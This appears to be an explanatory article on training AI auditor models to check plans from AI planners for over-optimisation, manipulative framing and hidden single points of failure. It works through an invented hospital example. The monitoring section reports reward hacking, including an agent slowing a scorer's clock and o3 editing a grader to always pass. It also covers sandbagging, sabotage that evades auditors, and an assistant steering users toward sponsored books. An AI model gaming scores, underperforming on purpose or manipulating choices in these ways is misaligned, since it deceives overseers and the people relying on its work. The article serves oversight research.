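# Training AI models to audit other systems' plans for over-optimisation, manipulative framing and hidden single points of failure

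## What an auditor model does

An auditor model is an AI model that looks for faults in another AI system's plan before anyone acts on it. The plan could be a research protocol, a procurement proposal or a new way of staffing a hospital. The system that writes the plan is called the planner. The auditor reads the plan, along with any supporting material, and reports faults. A judge, who may be a person or another model, then reads the plan and the auditor's findings and decides what to do. The auditor makes no decisions about the plan, so it is useful only if it improves the judge's decision.

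Researchers also call the planner a generator, proposer or policy, and the auditor a critic. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies a proposer, a critic and a judge, and compares this set-up with consultancy, in which one model argues for its own answer and no critic replies.

Some AI output hardly needs an auditor. A programmer can run code against tests. In a formal planning puzzle, the rules list what each action requires, so a checker can verify the plan line by line. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) prompts a model to check plans this way, looking up each action's preconditions, verifying that they hold, applying the action, and carrying the resulting state forward. But a plan to reorganise a hospital has no such rules to check it against, and its outcome is known only after the money has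 been spent.

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, faced the same difficulty with research plans. Running the experiments is slow and expensive, and in medicine trial and error is often infeasible. But researchers can often spot a plan's shortcomings in advance, so Goel and colleagues had a language model score each plan against a list of requirements extracted from a finished paper, and trained a planner on those scores. Human experts preferred the trained planner's plans to the original model's for 70% of machine-learning research goals. Criticising a plan before it is carried out therefore does provide usable information, though this grader had something close to an answer sheet, which the auditor of a new plan will not have. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes what a checker gives without an outcome to check as an approximate quality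 judgement. Choosing by that judgement improves results on average but does not guarantee any single result.

A plan auditor checks a plan's claims against data, contracts and arithmetic. This differs from alignment auditing, which Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) define in *AuditBench* as investigating AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviours. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 concealed behaviours such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and had an investigator agent probe each model over many turns and guess its concealed behaviour. The two kinds of audit can disagree, because a planner with a hidden goal can still write a good plan, and a bad plan can come from a planner that has no hidden goal but relies on a faulty simulator. Finding a fault in a plan therefore doesn't establish what caused it.

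### The hospital plan

In an invented example, three hospitals want to cut their average emergency wait of 60 minutes. An AI planner generates 100 candidate plans, scores each one in a simulator, and offers three of them to the managers.

| Plan | Cost | Predicted average wait |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 million | 32 minutes |
| B | 12 million | 34 minutes |
| C | 6 million | 40 minutes |

All three plans depend on one scheduling service, which has two backups. The managers judge the plans. An auditor would check each plan for over-optimisation, manipulative framing and hidden single points of failure.

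Over-optimisation means selecting plans so strongly for an imperfect score that the score rises while the real outcome improves little or gets worse. Goel and colleagues saw a mild case in early training runs, when their plans grew much longer. Longer plans have more chances to satisfy a grading item, and model graders tend to favour length, so the team had to impose a length limit. In the hospital case, the imperfect score is the simulator's predicted wait.

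Manipulative option-framing means presenting options so that their presentation, rather than their merits, steers the chooser. Even if every figure in the table is correct, the selection of these three plans out of 100 could push the managers towards one of them.

A single point of failure is one component, supplier, person or assumption whose failure alone would make the plan fail. It stays hidden when the plan appears to have protection that nobody has confirmed. That might happen here if both backups depend on something the main service also needs.

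### Origins, 2018 to 2022

The idea of having one AI system criticise another to help a judge goes back to *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). The paper proposes a game in which two AI agents receive a question or a proposed action, then take turns making short statements to convince a human judge. In one example, the agents debate where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare every feature of both places, because the debaters go straight to the points that could change the decision. A debater can win by exposing a single flaw in one of the opponent's arguments. The scheme depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder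 to lie than to refute a lie", and they treat whether this is true in a given setting as an empirical question.

They also gave a mathematical analogy, which fits a plan audit rather closely. Let $q$ be the question and let $H$ be the judge, idealised as a fast algorithm that returns yes or no. A judge working alone computes $H(q)$. A judge who only has to check a proposed answer $x$ can settle harder questions, of the form $\exists x.\ H(q,x)$: is there an answer the judge would accept? Add a critic who may raise any objection $y$, and the form becomes

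$$\exists x\, \forall y.\ H(q,x,y)$$

The question is whether there is an answer the judge would still accept whatever objection anyone raised. If $x$ is the plan and $y$ is the auditor's finding, this is an audit with one plan and one reply. Each further round of argument extends the range of questions a limited judge can settle. If the number of rounds grows polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can settle any question in the class PSPACE, which includes perfect play in any board game of limited length.

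The weak spot is the "for all $y$", which assumes that the critic plays perfectly and finds the decisive objection whenever one exists. A real auditor tries some objections and misses others, so when it raises none, how reassuring that is depends on how well it searched. In the original theory, the honest side might also have to simulate an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which a polynomial number is enough.

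Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate, so the first debate experiment used pictures. A judge network tried to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. With random pixels it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest debater won on 88.9% of images.

In 2022, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models to point out flaws in summaries (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*). People who saw eight model-written critiques of a summary found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. Some of the summaries were by human writers who had deliberately put in a subtle flaw and recorded it. These flaws are an early example of planted faults, which are put into a piece of work so that the correct finding is known. Readers caught the intended flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27%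 of the time without them. The writers of these misleading summaries judged assisted criticisms valid about as often as unassisted ones (71% against 73%).

In the same experiments, the models could often tell that a summary was flawed without being able to state the flaw in a form people could use. This gap matters for any auditor, and it did not shrink as the models grew. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) acknowledges that summaries are easy material, which people can evaluate in about ten minutes. A hospital plan is harder to evaluate, which limits how far the result applies to such plans. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Sandra Wachter, who studies ethics and law, similarly objected that later debate experiments used tests with answers that were clearly right or wrong.

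### Is finding a flaw easier than writing the plan?

Both lines of work depend on two assumptions. The first is that an auditor needs less skill to find a flaw in a plan than to write a good plan. The argument for this is that a plan fails if any essential step is wrong, so the auditor has to find only one such step. The second is that a judge needs less skill to check a flaw than to find it. Saunders and colleagues illustrate this with code, where verifying a bug that someone has pointed to is easier than finding one.

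*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) provides some evidence that models are better at checking answers than producing them. The researchers taught invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease, to models from four open-source families. They then tested separately whether the models could state each fact and whether they could recognise a correct statement of it. Recognition consistently came first, and it held up better when the models were later trained on unrelated material. However, after the researchers replaced a fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer when asked but still accepted the old one as correct too. An auditor with that defect would approve a plan based on out-of-date prices.

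Davidson and colleagues distinguish this factual advantage from a computational one (checking a solution to a hard problem) and an aesthetic one (recognising quality that is hard to measure objectively). A hospital plan has claims of all three kinds. The terms of a supplier's contract are a matter of fact, the staffing totals are arithmetic, and whether 10 million is well spent is closer to a judgement of quality. The auditor's advantage therefore probably varies from claim to claim within a single plan.

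Checking a plan may sometimes be no easier than writing one. According to *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025), false claims are easy to catch when they violate arithmetic, cited evidence or a formal specification, but catching others takes essentially the same expertise as producing the correct answer. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) adds that the research showing verification to be easier compares writing a solution with checking one against a given standard. The auditor of a new plan has no such standard. Saunders and colleagues concede the difficulty in the case of climate policy, where evaluating a proposal may raise complex economic questions that may in turn depend on predictions about the climate. In the hospitals, predicting whether nurses will accept a new shift pattern probably takes as much knowledge as designing one.

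One approach is to give the auditor a narrower task. The system in *Apodex 1.1* (2026) gives its checker a specific claim, the supporting evidence and the requirement the claim must meet, because a checker about as capable as the main agent can introduce a second chain of errors if it re-solves the whole problem. The system also keeps the checker's context separate from the main agent's so that the two don't share the same assumptions. This approach suits written claims much better than omissions, such as a missing backup arrangement, because the plan may contain no sentence about the omission to check.

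### What a finding contains

An objection such as "the plan relies on optimistic assumptions" is useless to the managers, even if true, because they cannot tell which assumption it concerns or what would change if it failed. In *Apodex 1.1*, useful feedback names the contested claim, the disconfirming evidence or failed check, and the required repair. For a plan with an unknown outcome the auditor often cannot specify the repair yet. What it can specify is a test. A useful finding on the hospital plan might look like this:

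| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim attacked | Plan A will cut the average wait to 32 minutes, 8 minutes less than plan C. |
| Evidence | The planner chose from 100 candidates using one simulator, and the 32-minute figure comes from that same simulator. The plan reports no independent check. |
| Consequence | If the real waits under A and C turn out about equal, the hospitals pay 4 million extra for no shorter wait. |
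| Test | Run A and C through a second model, built separately, using patient records the planner did not have. |

The evidence matters most for the managers, who act as the judge, because it lets them check the point in the plan themselves instead of deciding which of two confident AI systems to believe. The consequence shows them how much the point matters, since a true finding with a trivial consequence should not hold up a decision. If the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, they can run the test. This finding does not establish that plan A is worse than plan C, and an auditor that claimed it did would be overstating the finding.

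### Measuring an auditor

Three numbers describe how well an auditor performs. Recall is the share of real faults that the auditor reports. The false-positive rate is the share of sound plans that it flags. Precision is the share of its findings that are real faults. In another invented example, an auditor reviews 200 plans, half of them sound and half carrying exactly one planted fault, and may report at most one finding per plan.

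| | Reports the planted fault | Reports something that is not a fault | Reports nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 plans with a planted fault | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| 100 sound plans | – | 15 | 85 |

Recall is 70% (70 out of 100), and the false-positive rate is 15% (15 out of 100). The auditor made 95 findings, of which 70 were correct, so precision is about 74%. A scorer who checked only whether the auditor flagged each faulty plan would count 80 successes, including ten where the auditor would have sent the judge after the wrong problem.

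Precision also depends on how common faults are. If the same auditor reviews 1,000 plans of which only 100 are faulty, it still makes 70 correct findings and 10 wrong ones on the faulty plans, but it now also flags 135 of the 900 sound plans. Precision drops to about 33%. Recall alone is even less informative, because an auditor that raises every possible objection to every plan will score very well on it. The audit protocol in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) therefore requires sensitivity (another name for recall) and specificity (the share of sound cases left unflagged) to be reported together or not at all.

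The large test closest to plan auditing measured how well AI reviewers find errors in scientific papers. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors, from subtle to blatant, in 30 recent preprints and ran twelve AI reviewing systems on them. The highest detection rate was 70.6% on astrophysics papers and 81.1% on machine learning papers. Given the same one-sentence instruction on the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Two small open-weights reviewers fine-tuned on review data found under 3% of the errors in either field. This suggests that training a model on reviews does not by itself teach it to find errors, though the models' size may explain part of the failure.

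False-positive rates were below 10% for most systems. That figure is not directly comparable with the 15% above, because Zubeldia and colleagues assessed each issue the systems raised on unaltered papers, and some of those issues were real mistakes by the original authors. Recall could well be lower on plans than on papers. The benchmark used objective errors that a reader can locate in the text, such as a flipped sign or a misquoted source, whereas a plan may present a slanted choice of options without any line being wrong.

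## Checking a plan for over-optimisation

Goodhart's law is the adage "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart published the idea behind it in a 1975 paper on monetary management. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trace the modern wording to 1996 and study the law in language models that optimise a learned score.

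A planner that searches for the lowest wait in the hospital simulator will find some plans that do shorten waits, some whose benefit the simulator overestimates, and some that lower the average wait by making something else worse. Their scores look alike, so the auditor has to estimate how much of a plan's advantage would remain with real patients.

### The optimiser's curse

A simulator can mislead even if its estimates are right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that someone who takes unbiased estimates at face value and picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than estimated. This happens because a high estimate can come from a good option or a lucky error, and choosing the highest estimate favours both.

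*Optimizer's curse* quotes a simple example in which three options are all truly worth zero and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate averages zero, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so a person who chooses the option with the highest estimate expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. The disappointment grows with the number of options, and *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* puts it at about two standard deviations for 30 options.

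The curse weakens when the options really differ in value, though less quickly than Smith and Winkler first reported. In 2007 they corrected an error in their simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22, and the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the expected disappointment drops to 0.07 and the chooser picks the best option 98% of the time. The options left at the end of a long search are often close in value, so a plan auditor will usually be working where the curse is strong.

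### Correcting the hospital figures

Suppose the true reduction in the average wait is normally distributed among plans of this kind, with a mean of 10 minutes and a standard deviation of 5. The simulator adds an independent error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5. Its scores then have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{25+25}$, or about 7.1 minutes.

The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Here that is $10 + 2.5 \times 7.1$, or about 28 minutes. The reduction claimed for Plan A is also 28 minutes, from 60 to 32. A search of this size would produce about the same figure, so the managers shouldn't read it as a sign that the planner found something extraordinary.

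To work out how much of the 28 minutes is real, the auditor can use a formula that Gao and colleagues give for a score made up of the truth plus independent noise. Let $X$ be the true reduction, $Z$ the simulator's error (zero on average) and $\hat{x}$ the simulator's score. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{x}] = \mathbb{E}[X] + (\hat{x} - \mathbb{E}[X])\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

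The formula moves each plan's score towards the average. Both variances are 25 here, so it keeps half of each score's distance from the average. Plan A scores 18 minutes above the average, so its expected reduction is 9 minutes above the average, or 19 minutes.

| Plan | Predicted reduction | Predicted wait | Corrected reduction | Corrected wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 32 | 19 | 41 |
| B | 26 | 34 | 18 | 42 |
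| C | 20 | 40 | 15 | 45 |

The auditor has to correct every plan. If it corrected only the winner, it would compare A's corrected 41 minutes with C's uncorrected 40 and wrongly report that C is better. When both are corrected, A still leads, but by 4 minutes instead of 8.

The correction may change the decision. A costs 4 million more than C, which is 0.5 million for each extra minute saved on the planner's figures and 1 million after the correction. Managers willing to pay 0.7 million a minute would choose A from the planner's table and C from the corrected one. Under the same assumptions, there is also about a one in five chance that C would cut waits more than A.

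Smith and Winkler recommend this kind of Bayesian adjustment and call it "disciplined skepticism", but its weak point is the assumed numbers, because it needs a prior belief about how good such plans usually are. The auditor can get part of that prior from the search itself, but only if the planner hands over all 100 scores and not just those of its three finalists. The mean and variance of the 100 scores should be near 10 and 50. The hospitals can estimate the error variance by comparing the simulator's forecasts for past reorganisations with what happened, and subtracting that estimate from 50 gives the variance of the true reductions. Estimating the whole population of options along with each option is called hierarchical Bayesian analysis, and *The optimizer's curse* (2026) identifies it as the method of both Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar one a year later.

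### When more searching makes things worse

In the calculation above, a longer search never makes the result worse. The best of 1,000 plans would score about 33 minutes and deliver about 21. The shortfall is larger than with 100 plans, but the result is better. If this were the whole problem, the managers could run the planner for as long as they liked and discount the winning plan's score.

In 2022, Gao and colleagues studied what happens when a language model is optimised against a proxy for quality. Measuring true quality with human raters would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of the humans. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's preferences, optimised against a proxy, and tracked the gold score. It rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The experiments used models of the GPT-3 generation,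 so the numbers are out of date, but later work still builds on the paper's curves.

They measured optimisation pressure by how far the optimised model $\pi$ had moved from the initial model $\pi_{\text{init}}$:

$$d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores change the model itself. The gold reward $R$ followed a different curve for each:

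$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ reflects how much true reward the optimisation gains at first, and $\beta$ how fast the gain wears off. Each method has its own values. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. By $d = \alpha/\beta$ the gain is gone, and beyond that the result is worse than no optimisation. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it still held when they checked it at $n = 60{,}000$, which is better support than a fit to the data used to choose it.

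Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$, so they withstood more optimisation. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy (the model being optimised) gained less from optimisation but did not over-optimise more. This comparison covered only two policy sizes, and Gao and colleagues warn that the curves may no longer hold once models are capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, so a more capable planner may still be harder to audit.

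*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for answer length did not fix the over-optimisation and may have made it worse. This is a reason for caution about the length limit that Goel and colleagues put on their research plans, since blocking one known way to raise a score leaves the others open. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but did not find an explicit law for its effect.

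The hospital planner used best-of-$n$, with the simulator as its proxy. For this method $D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - (n-1)/n$, so picking the best of 100 gives $d \approx 1.9$ whatever the plans are about. The auditor can't tell from this whether the planner has passed the peak, because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the simulator and nobody has measured them. The shape of the curve probably carries over, along with the explanation for it. Gao and colleagues use four types of Goodhart effect that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished in 2018. The hospital cases here are invented.

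| Type | What goes wrong | Hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The score contains noise, and selection favours lucky noise. | The simulator overrates A by chance. |
| Extremal | The search reaches cases unlike those on which the score was reliable. | A fills 98% of beds, but the simulator's records stop at 90%. |
| Causal | The score rewards something that accompanies success without producing it. | Quiet waiting rooms go with short waits, so the simulator favours a plan that moves patients into a corridor. |
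| Adversarial | The planner deliberately manipulates the score. | The planner finds a bug in the simulator and writes A around it. |

The optimiser's curse is the regressional type, and the correction in the previous table handles only that type. Gao and colleagues think the extremal type caused most of the decline in their curves. By their analysis, refitting the proxy on fresh data during the search should reduce the extremal type but not the regressional type.

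### Five tests, in order

The auditor should first ask how many candidates the planner searched and how it chose among them. Under the hospital assumptions, the winner's expected shortfall is about 3 minutes for the best of 3 plans, 7 for the best of 30 and 9 for the best of 100. A hundred small variations on one idea share most of their errors, so they amount to far fewer than a hundred independent draws. The auditor should also ask about training, because a planner trained against the simulator may submit a single plan that already reflects millions of scored attempts.

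The next test is to rescore the finalists with an independent measure, such as a separately built second simulator. If its errors are also 5 minutes and independent of the first simulator's, A should score about 19 minutes. A score of 19 would therefore be consistent with ordinary luck, but a score below about 5 would be hard to explain by noise and would suggest that A exploits something peculiar to the first simulator. This test misses errors that both simulators share. For example, if both assume that nurses will accept the new shifts, their scores could match and still be wrong. Gao and colleagues raise a similar worry about their own set-up, where the reward models' errors may be substantially correlated. The managers should also avoid picking a new winner by the second score alone, because that would bring the curse back.

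One rescoring will not settle the choice between A and C either. The error in the difference between two rescored plans has a standard deviation of about 7 minutes, and the expected lead is only 4 minutes. Repeated runs of the second simulator would average out its random variation but would not correct a mistaken assumption in it.

Varying the assumptions shows whether the ranking depends on a number nobody knows well. Suppose A departs further from current practice than C, so that the simulator's error for A has a standard deviation of 8 minutes instead of 5. The formula then gives A a wait of about 45 minutes, the same as C, and C costs 4 million less. The auditor can also change the simulator's inputs, such as winter arrivals or staff sickness. A plan tuned closely to one set of inputs may lose its lead after a small change. But the auditor can vary only the assumptions it has identified,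 over ranges it has to guess, and varying them one at a time can miss a bad combination.

The auditor next checks for harm to goals that the score leaves out. Treating sprained wrists before chest pain could lower the average wait while the sickest patients wait longer. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed in 2020 that, under certain conditions, optimising a proxy that omits relevant features can lead to unlimited losses, and Gao and colleagues note that the result doesn't depend on the method of optimisation. For the hospitals, the auditor could list outcomes such as deaths, return visits, waits for the most urgent patients and staff turnover, then look in the plan for anything that would worsen them. This search will miss harm to any goal missing from the list, and the managers will still have to decide whether the harms it finds are worth accepting.

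Last, the auditor should compare the winner, A, with less optimised plans. It could divide the 100 candidates into ten groups of ten, take the simulator's favourite from each, and rescore those ten plans and A with the independent measure. Under the hospital assumptions, the group winners should cut waits by about 15 minutes on average and A by about 19. If A does no better than the group winners, the extra searching may have raised the simulator's score without improving the plan. This comparison is a rough version of the curves that Gao and colleagues drew. It relies on a single noisy score for A, so it can detect only a large loss, and it misses any problem that the independent measure misses.

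A plan that fails the first test isn't necessarily bad. Any option chosen by a search is probably overrated, so an auditor that reported over-optimisation whenever a planner had compared several options would flag nearly every plan. The finding is useful when correcting the estimate changes which option to choose or how much to pay for it, as it might for A and C.

### How well models detect score-gaming

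The first three types of Goodhart effect need no intent, but the adversarial type involves deliberate gaming. AI models differ widely in how often they do this. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports figures from Gray Swan, an AI security company, on how often models pursued a score instead of the task across 25 test scenarios. The rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. An auditor's initial suspicion of gaming should therefore depend on which model wrote the plan.

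The best measurements of detection come from transcripts, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, released MALT, a dataset of 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on software and research tasks. It includes 103 unprompted cases of reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. It also includes many cases of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, but METR produced most of these by instructing a model to sabotage its work and then removing traces of the instruction from its reasoning. For comparison, reviewers confirmed 1,014 transcripts as benign.

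METR asked language models to read each transcript in chunks and rate it from 0 to 10 for misbehaviour. At a threshold that flagged 5% of benign runs, the best auditors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. Some of the misbehaviour they missed was obvious. One agent, asked to speed up a program, changed the scorer's clock so that time appeared to pass a thousand times more slowly. The code included a comment about shrinking the scorer's notion of time. The auditor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the run a 0 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers.

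*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reran the test with two of METR's original models and three newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At the same 5% false-positive rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. In one case that every auditor caught, OpenAI's o3 had edited the function that graded its programs so that it always returned a pass. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to do the audit under METR's prompt.

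Newer models may not account for the whole improvement. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary that appears to describe the same study, reports that GPT-5 caught about 98% of the reward hacking. GPT-5 was already the best auditor in METR's test. With so few positive cases, a different sample or threshold could explain much of the gap.

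According to OpenTools, auditing still missed subtle cases of reward hacking and produced 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. Precision was therefore only 40%, and low precision is common when faults are rare. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not yet feasible where people must catch nearly every case. Managers with one plan to approve are closer to needing to catch every case than to estimating how common faults are.

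Even the detection rates probably overstate what an auditor would achieve on plans. METR found its reward-hacking cases through anomalous scores, keyword searches and some automated screening, so the test leaves out hacks that nobody noticed. Transcripts are also easier to audit than plans. When an agent cheats on a coding task, the transcript usually contains the offending line, and the task's rules forbid it. Over-optimisation by selection leaves no such line, because the overrating arises when the planner keeps the highest-scoring of its 100 candidates, each of which may be an honest attempt.

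For auditing plans, sandbagging is a closer comparison than reward hacking, because it may leave nothing suspicious in the output. When METR hid the agents' reasoning from the auditors, detection of sandbagging got worse, while detection of reward hacking hardly changed. Plan auditors normally don't see the planner's reasoning either.

Redwood Research's *Research sabotage in ML codebases* is closer still to a plan audit. Its auditors receive a finished paper with its code, sabotaged half of the time, and estimate the probability of sabotage. One sabotaged version reverses a paper's main finding only by testing four different animals and cutting the training data from 10,000 samples to 1,000. Either change could pass for an ordinary design decision, as could a convenient assumption in a hospital simulator.

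An auditor can also be too ready to believe what it reads. Hall and Thompson quote METR's warnings from its investigation of a swarm of AI agents that hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR had to delegate much of the reading to AI, and found that GPT-5.6 Sol would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reviewing. A plan auditor with that habit would treat the simulator as the right measure because the planner did. The managers can make the auditor's job easier by requiring the planner to hand over its log, including all 100 candidates, their scores and any changes to the simulator. The auditor could then look for tampering much as it would in a transcript, and it would have the numbers it needs to correct the winner's score.

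## Checking how the options are presented

After correcting the scores, the auditor checks the list of options. The planner chose which three plans to show the managers, in what order and in what words. To find out whether those choices favour one plan, the auditor has to compare this list with other honest ways of presenting the same decision.

### Persuasion and manipulation

The managers want advice, so arguing for one option isn't a fault in the plan. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing what someone believes or does. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and it works only if the evidence survives the person's scrutiny. Manipulation gets around that scrutiny by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information.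 Coercion, which forcibly restricts the options, and nudging, which rearranges them, are related but distinct.

The main dispute is whether manipulation has to cause harm. Akbulut and colleagues hold that it wrongs people even when it fails or leads them to a good choice, because it undermines their ability to decide for themselves. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. If a planner used a trick to steer the managers towards the best plan, Akbulut and colleagues would still call it manipulation, but the Act would probably not prohibit it.

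Judging the process suits an auditor, who can inspect the presentation before the decision but can't yet see the outcome. But this standard can be too broad, because some plan has to come first on the page and some readers will favour whatever comes first. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, point out that the boundary between helpful persuasion, appropriate personalisation and covert manipulation often depends on the user, the subject and the history of the conversation. They regard what manipulation-free behaviour looks like as an open question.

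Many definitions also require manipulation to be deliberate, but a plan rarely shows why its author wrote it that way. An auditor can instead test whether presenting the options differently changes the choice.

### Devices that steer a choice

All the hospital examples below are invented. Only the first comes from the planner's original table.

| Device | How it steers | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
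| Decoy | An option that is plainly worse than one rival makes that rival look good. | B costs more than A and leaves a longer wait. |
| Anchoring | An early number sets the scale for later ones. | The plan opens with a new wing for 40 million, which nobody had proposed, so 10 million looks modest. |
| Default | One option takes effect if the chooser does nothing. | A goes ahead on 1 May unless the managers object. |
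| Gain and loss wording | The same difference sounds worse as a loss. | "C costs every patient 8 minutes" replaces "A saves every patient 8 minutes". |
| Uneven detail about risks | The option with more warnings looks riskier. | The plan spends a page on C's staffing problems and doesn't mention that A fills 98% of beds. |
| Omitted option | Nobody can choose what isn't on the list. | The planner found a plan D, with a cost of 7 million and a predicted wait of 35 minutes, and left it out. |

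The line is hard to draw for defaults. A default rearranges a choice without restricting it, so it would count as a nudge under Akbulut and colleagues' scheme. But it gives the managers no reason to prefer A, and a busy board might approve A by not replying.

Describing some options in more detail than others may matter more than the order in which they are listed. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book, using either a search engine or a chat assistant built on one of five language models. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When the assistant listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% of people chose one, against 20% expected by chance. That rose to 61.2% when the researchers told the assistant to promote them. The sponsored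 books were picked at random and so were no better on average, which means the difference came from what the assistant wrote.

Salvi and colleagues then looked at which tactics were associated with users choosing sponsored books. The two strongest predictors were the assistant attaching caveats and warnings to rival books and describing them flatly. Its descriptions of sponsored books were on average 67 words longer. It praised sponsored books enthusiastically in nearly every case, so there was too little variation to show whether praise mattered. Because the models picked their own tactics in each conversation, these are only associations. Some conversations may have differed in ways that both led the assistant to hedge more and made the sponsored book easier to sell.

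In a few seconds, an auditor can count the words and warnings that a plan gives each option. Unequal counts are only a hint of biased framing, because a riskier option deserves more warnings. It is more useful to check, for each option, whether the supporting documents mention risks that the plan leaves out.

### The decoy in numbers

B costs 2 million more than A and its predicted wait is 2 minutes longer, so it is worse on both measures. It costs twice as much as C, but its predicted wait is 6 minutes shorter. Including B therefore makes A look good but not C. B is still worse than A after the scores are corrected for selection, because its corrected wait is 42 minutes and A's is 41.

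Suppose the auditor shows A and C to 100 readers, and all three plans to another 100.

| Plans shown | Choose A | Choose B | Choose C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 50 | – | 50 |
| A, B and C | 65 | 0 | 35 |

Nobody wants B, but adding it moves 15 in every 100 readers from C to A. If each reader had a fixed ranking of the plans, adding B could take readers away from A or C, but it could never raise A's share.

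Chance could still explain part of the shift. With 100 readers in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 1 to 29 points. An auditor would need nearly 1,600 readers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point shift.

B can also change readers' choices legitimately, by giving them information. A reader who knows little about hospital costs might learn from B that a 34-minute wait can cost 12 million, and reasonably conclude that A is good value. To separate this from a decoy effect, the auditor can first show both groups the costs and predicted waits of all 100 candidates. If B still adds 15 points to A's share, new information about prices is unlikely to explain the increase.

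B may deserve a place on the list. Under the assumptions used to correct the scores, the predictions are so noisy that there is about a two in five chance B would cut waits more than A. A manager might also want B as a fallback if A runs into a legal obstacle. In that case, the planner should label B as a fallback and state plainly that it costs more and is predicted to cut waits less.

### Tests an auditor can run

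Each framing test changes one feature of the presentation, leaves the facts alone and measures how often the choice changes. For plan A, the steering effect is

$$s = P(\text{choose A} \mid \text{planner's version}) - P(\text{choose A} \mid \text{altered version})$$

In the decoy example, $s$ is 15 percentage points. Each human reader should see only one version, because someone who has read the first will remember it. Language models can also act as readers, and the auditor can run them many times from a fresh start, but their answers vary even when the text is the same, so the auditor has to repeat the planner's own version to measure the normal variation.

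In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a similar baseline to study customer-service assistants. They asked each model to choose between two options 20 times without giving it a goal. They kept a scenario only if at least 12 answers clearly picked an option and at least 80% of those picked the same one. This made it unlikely that a later change in the recommendation was random.

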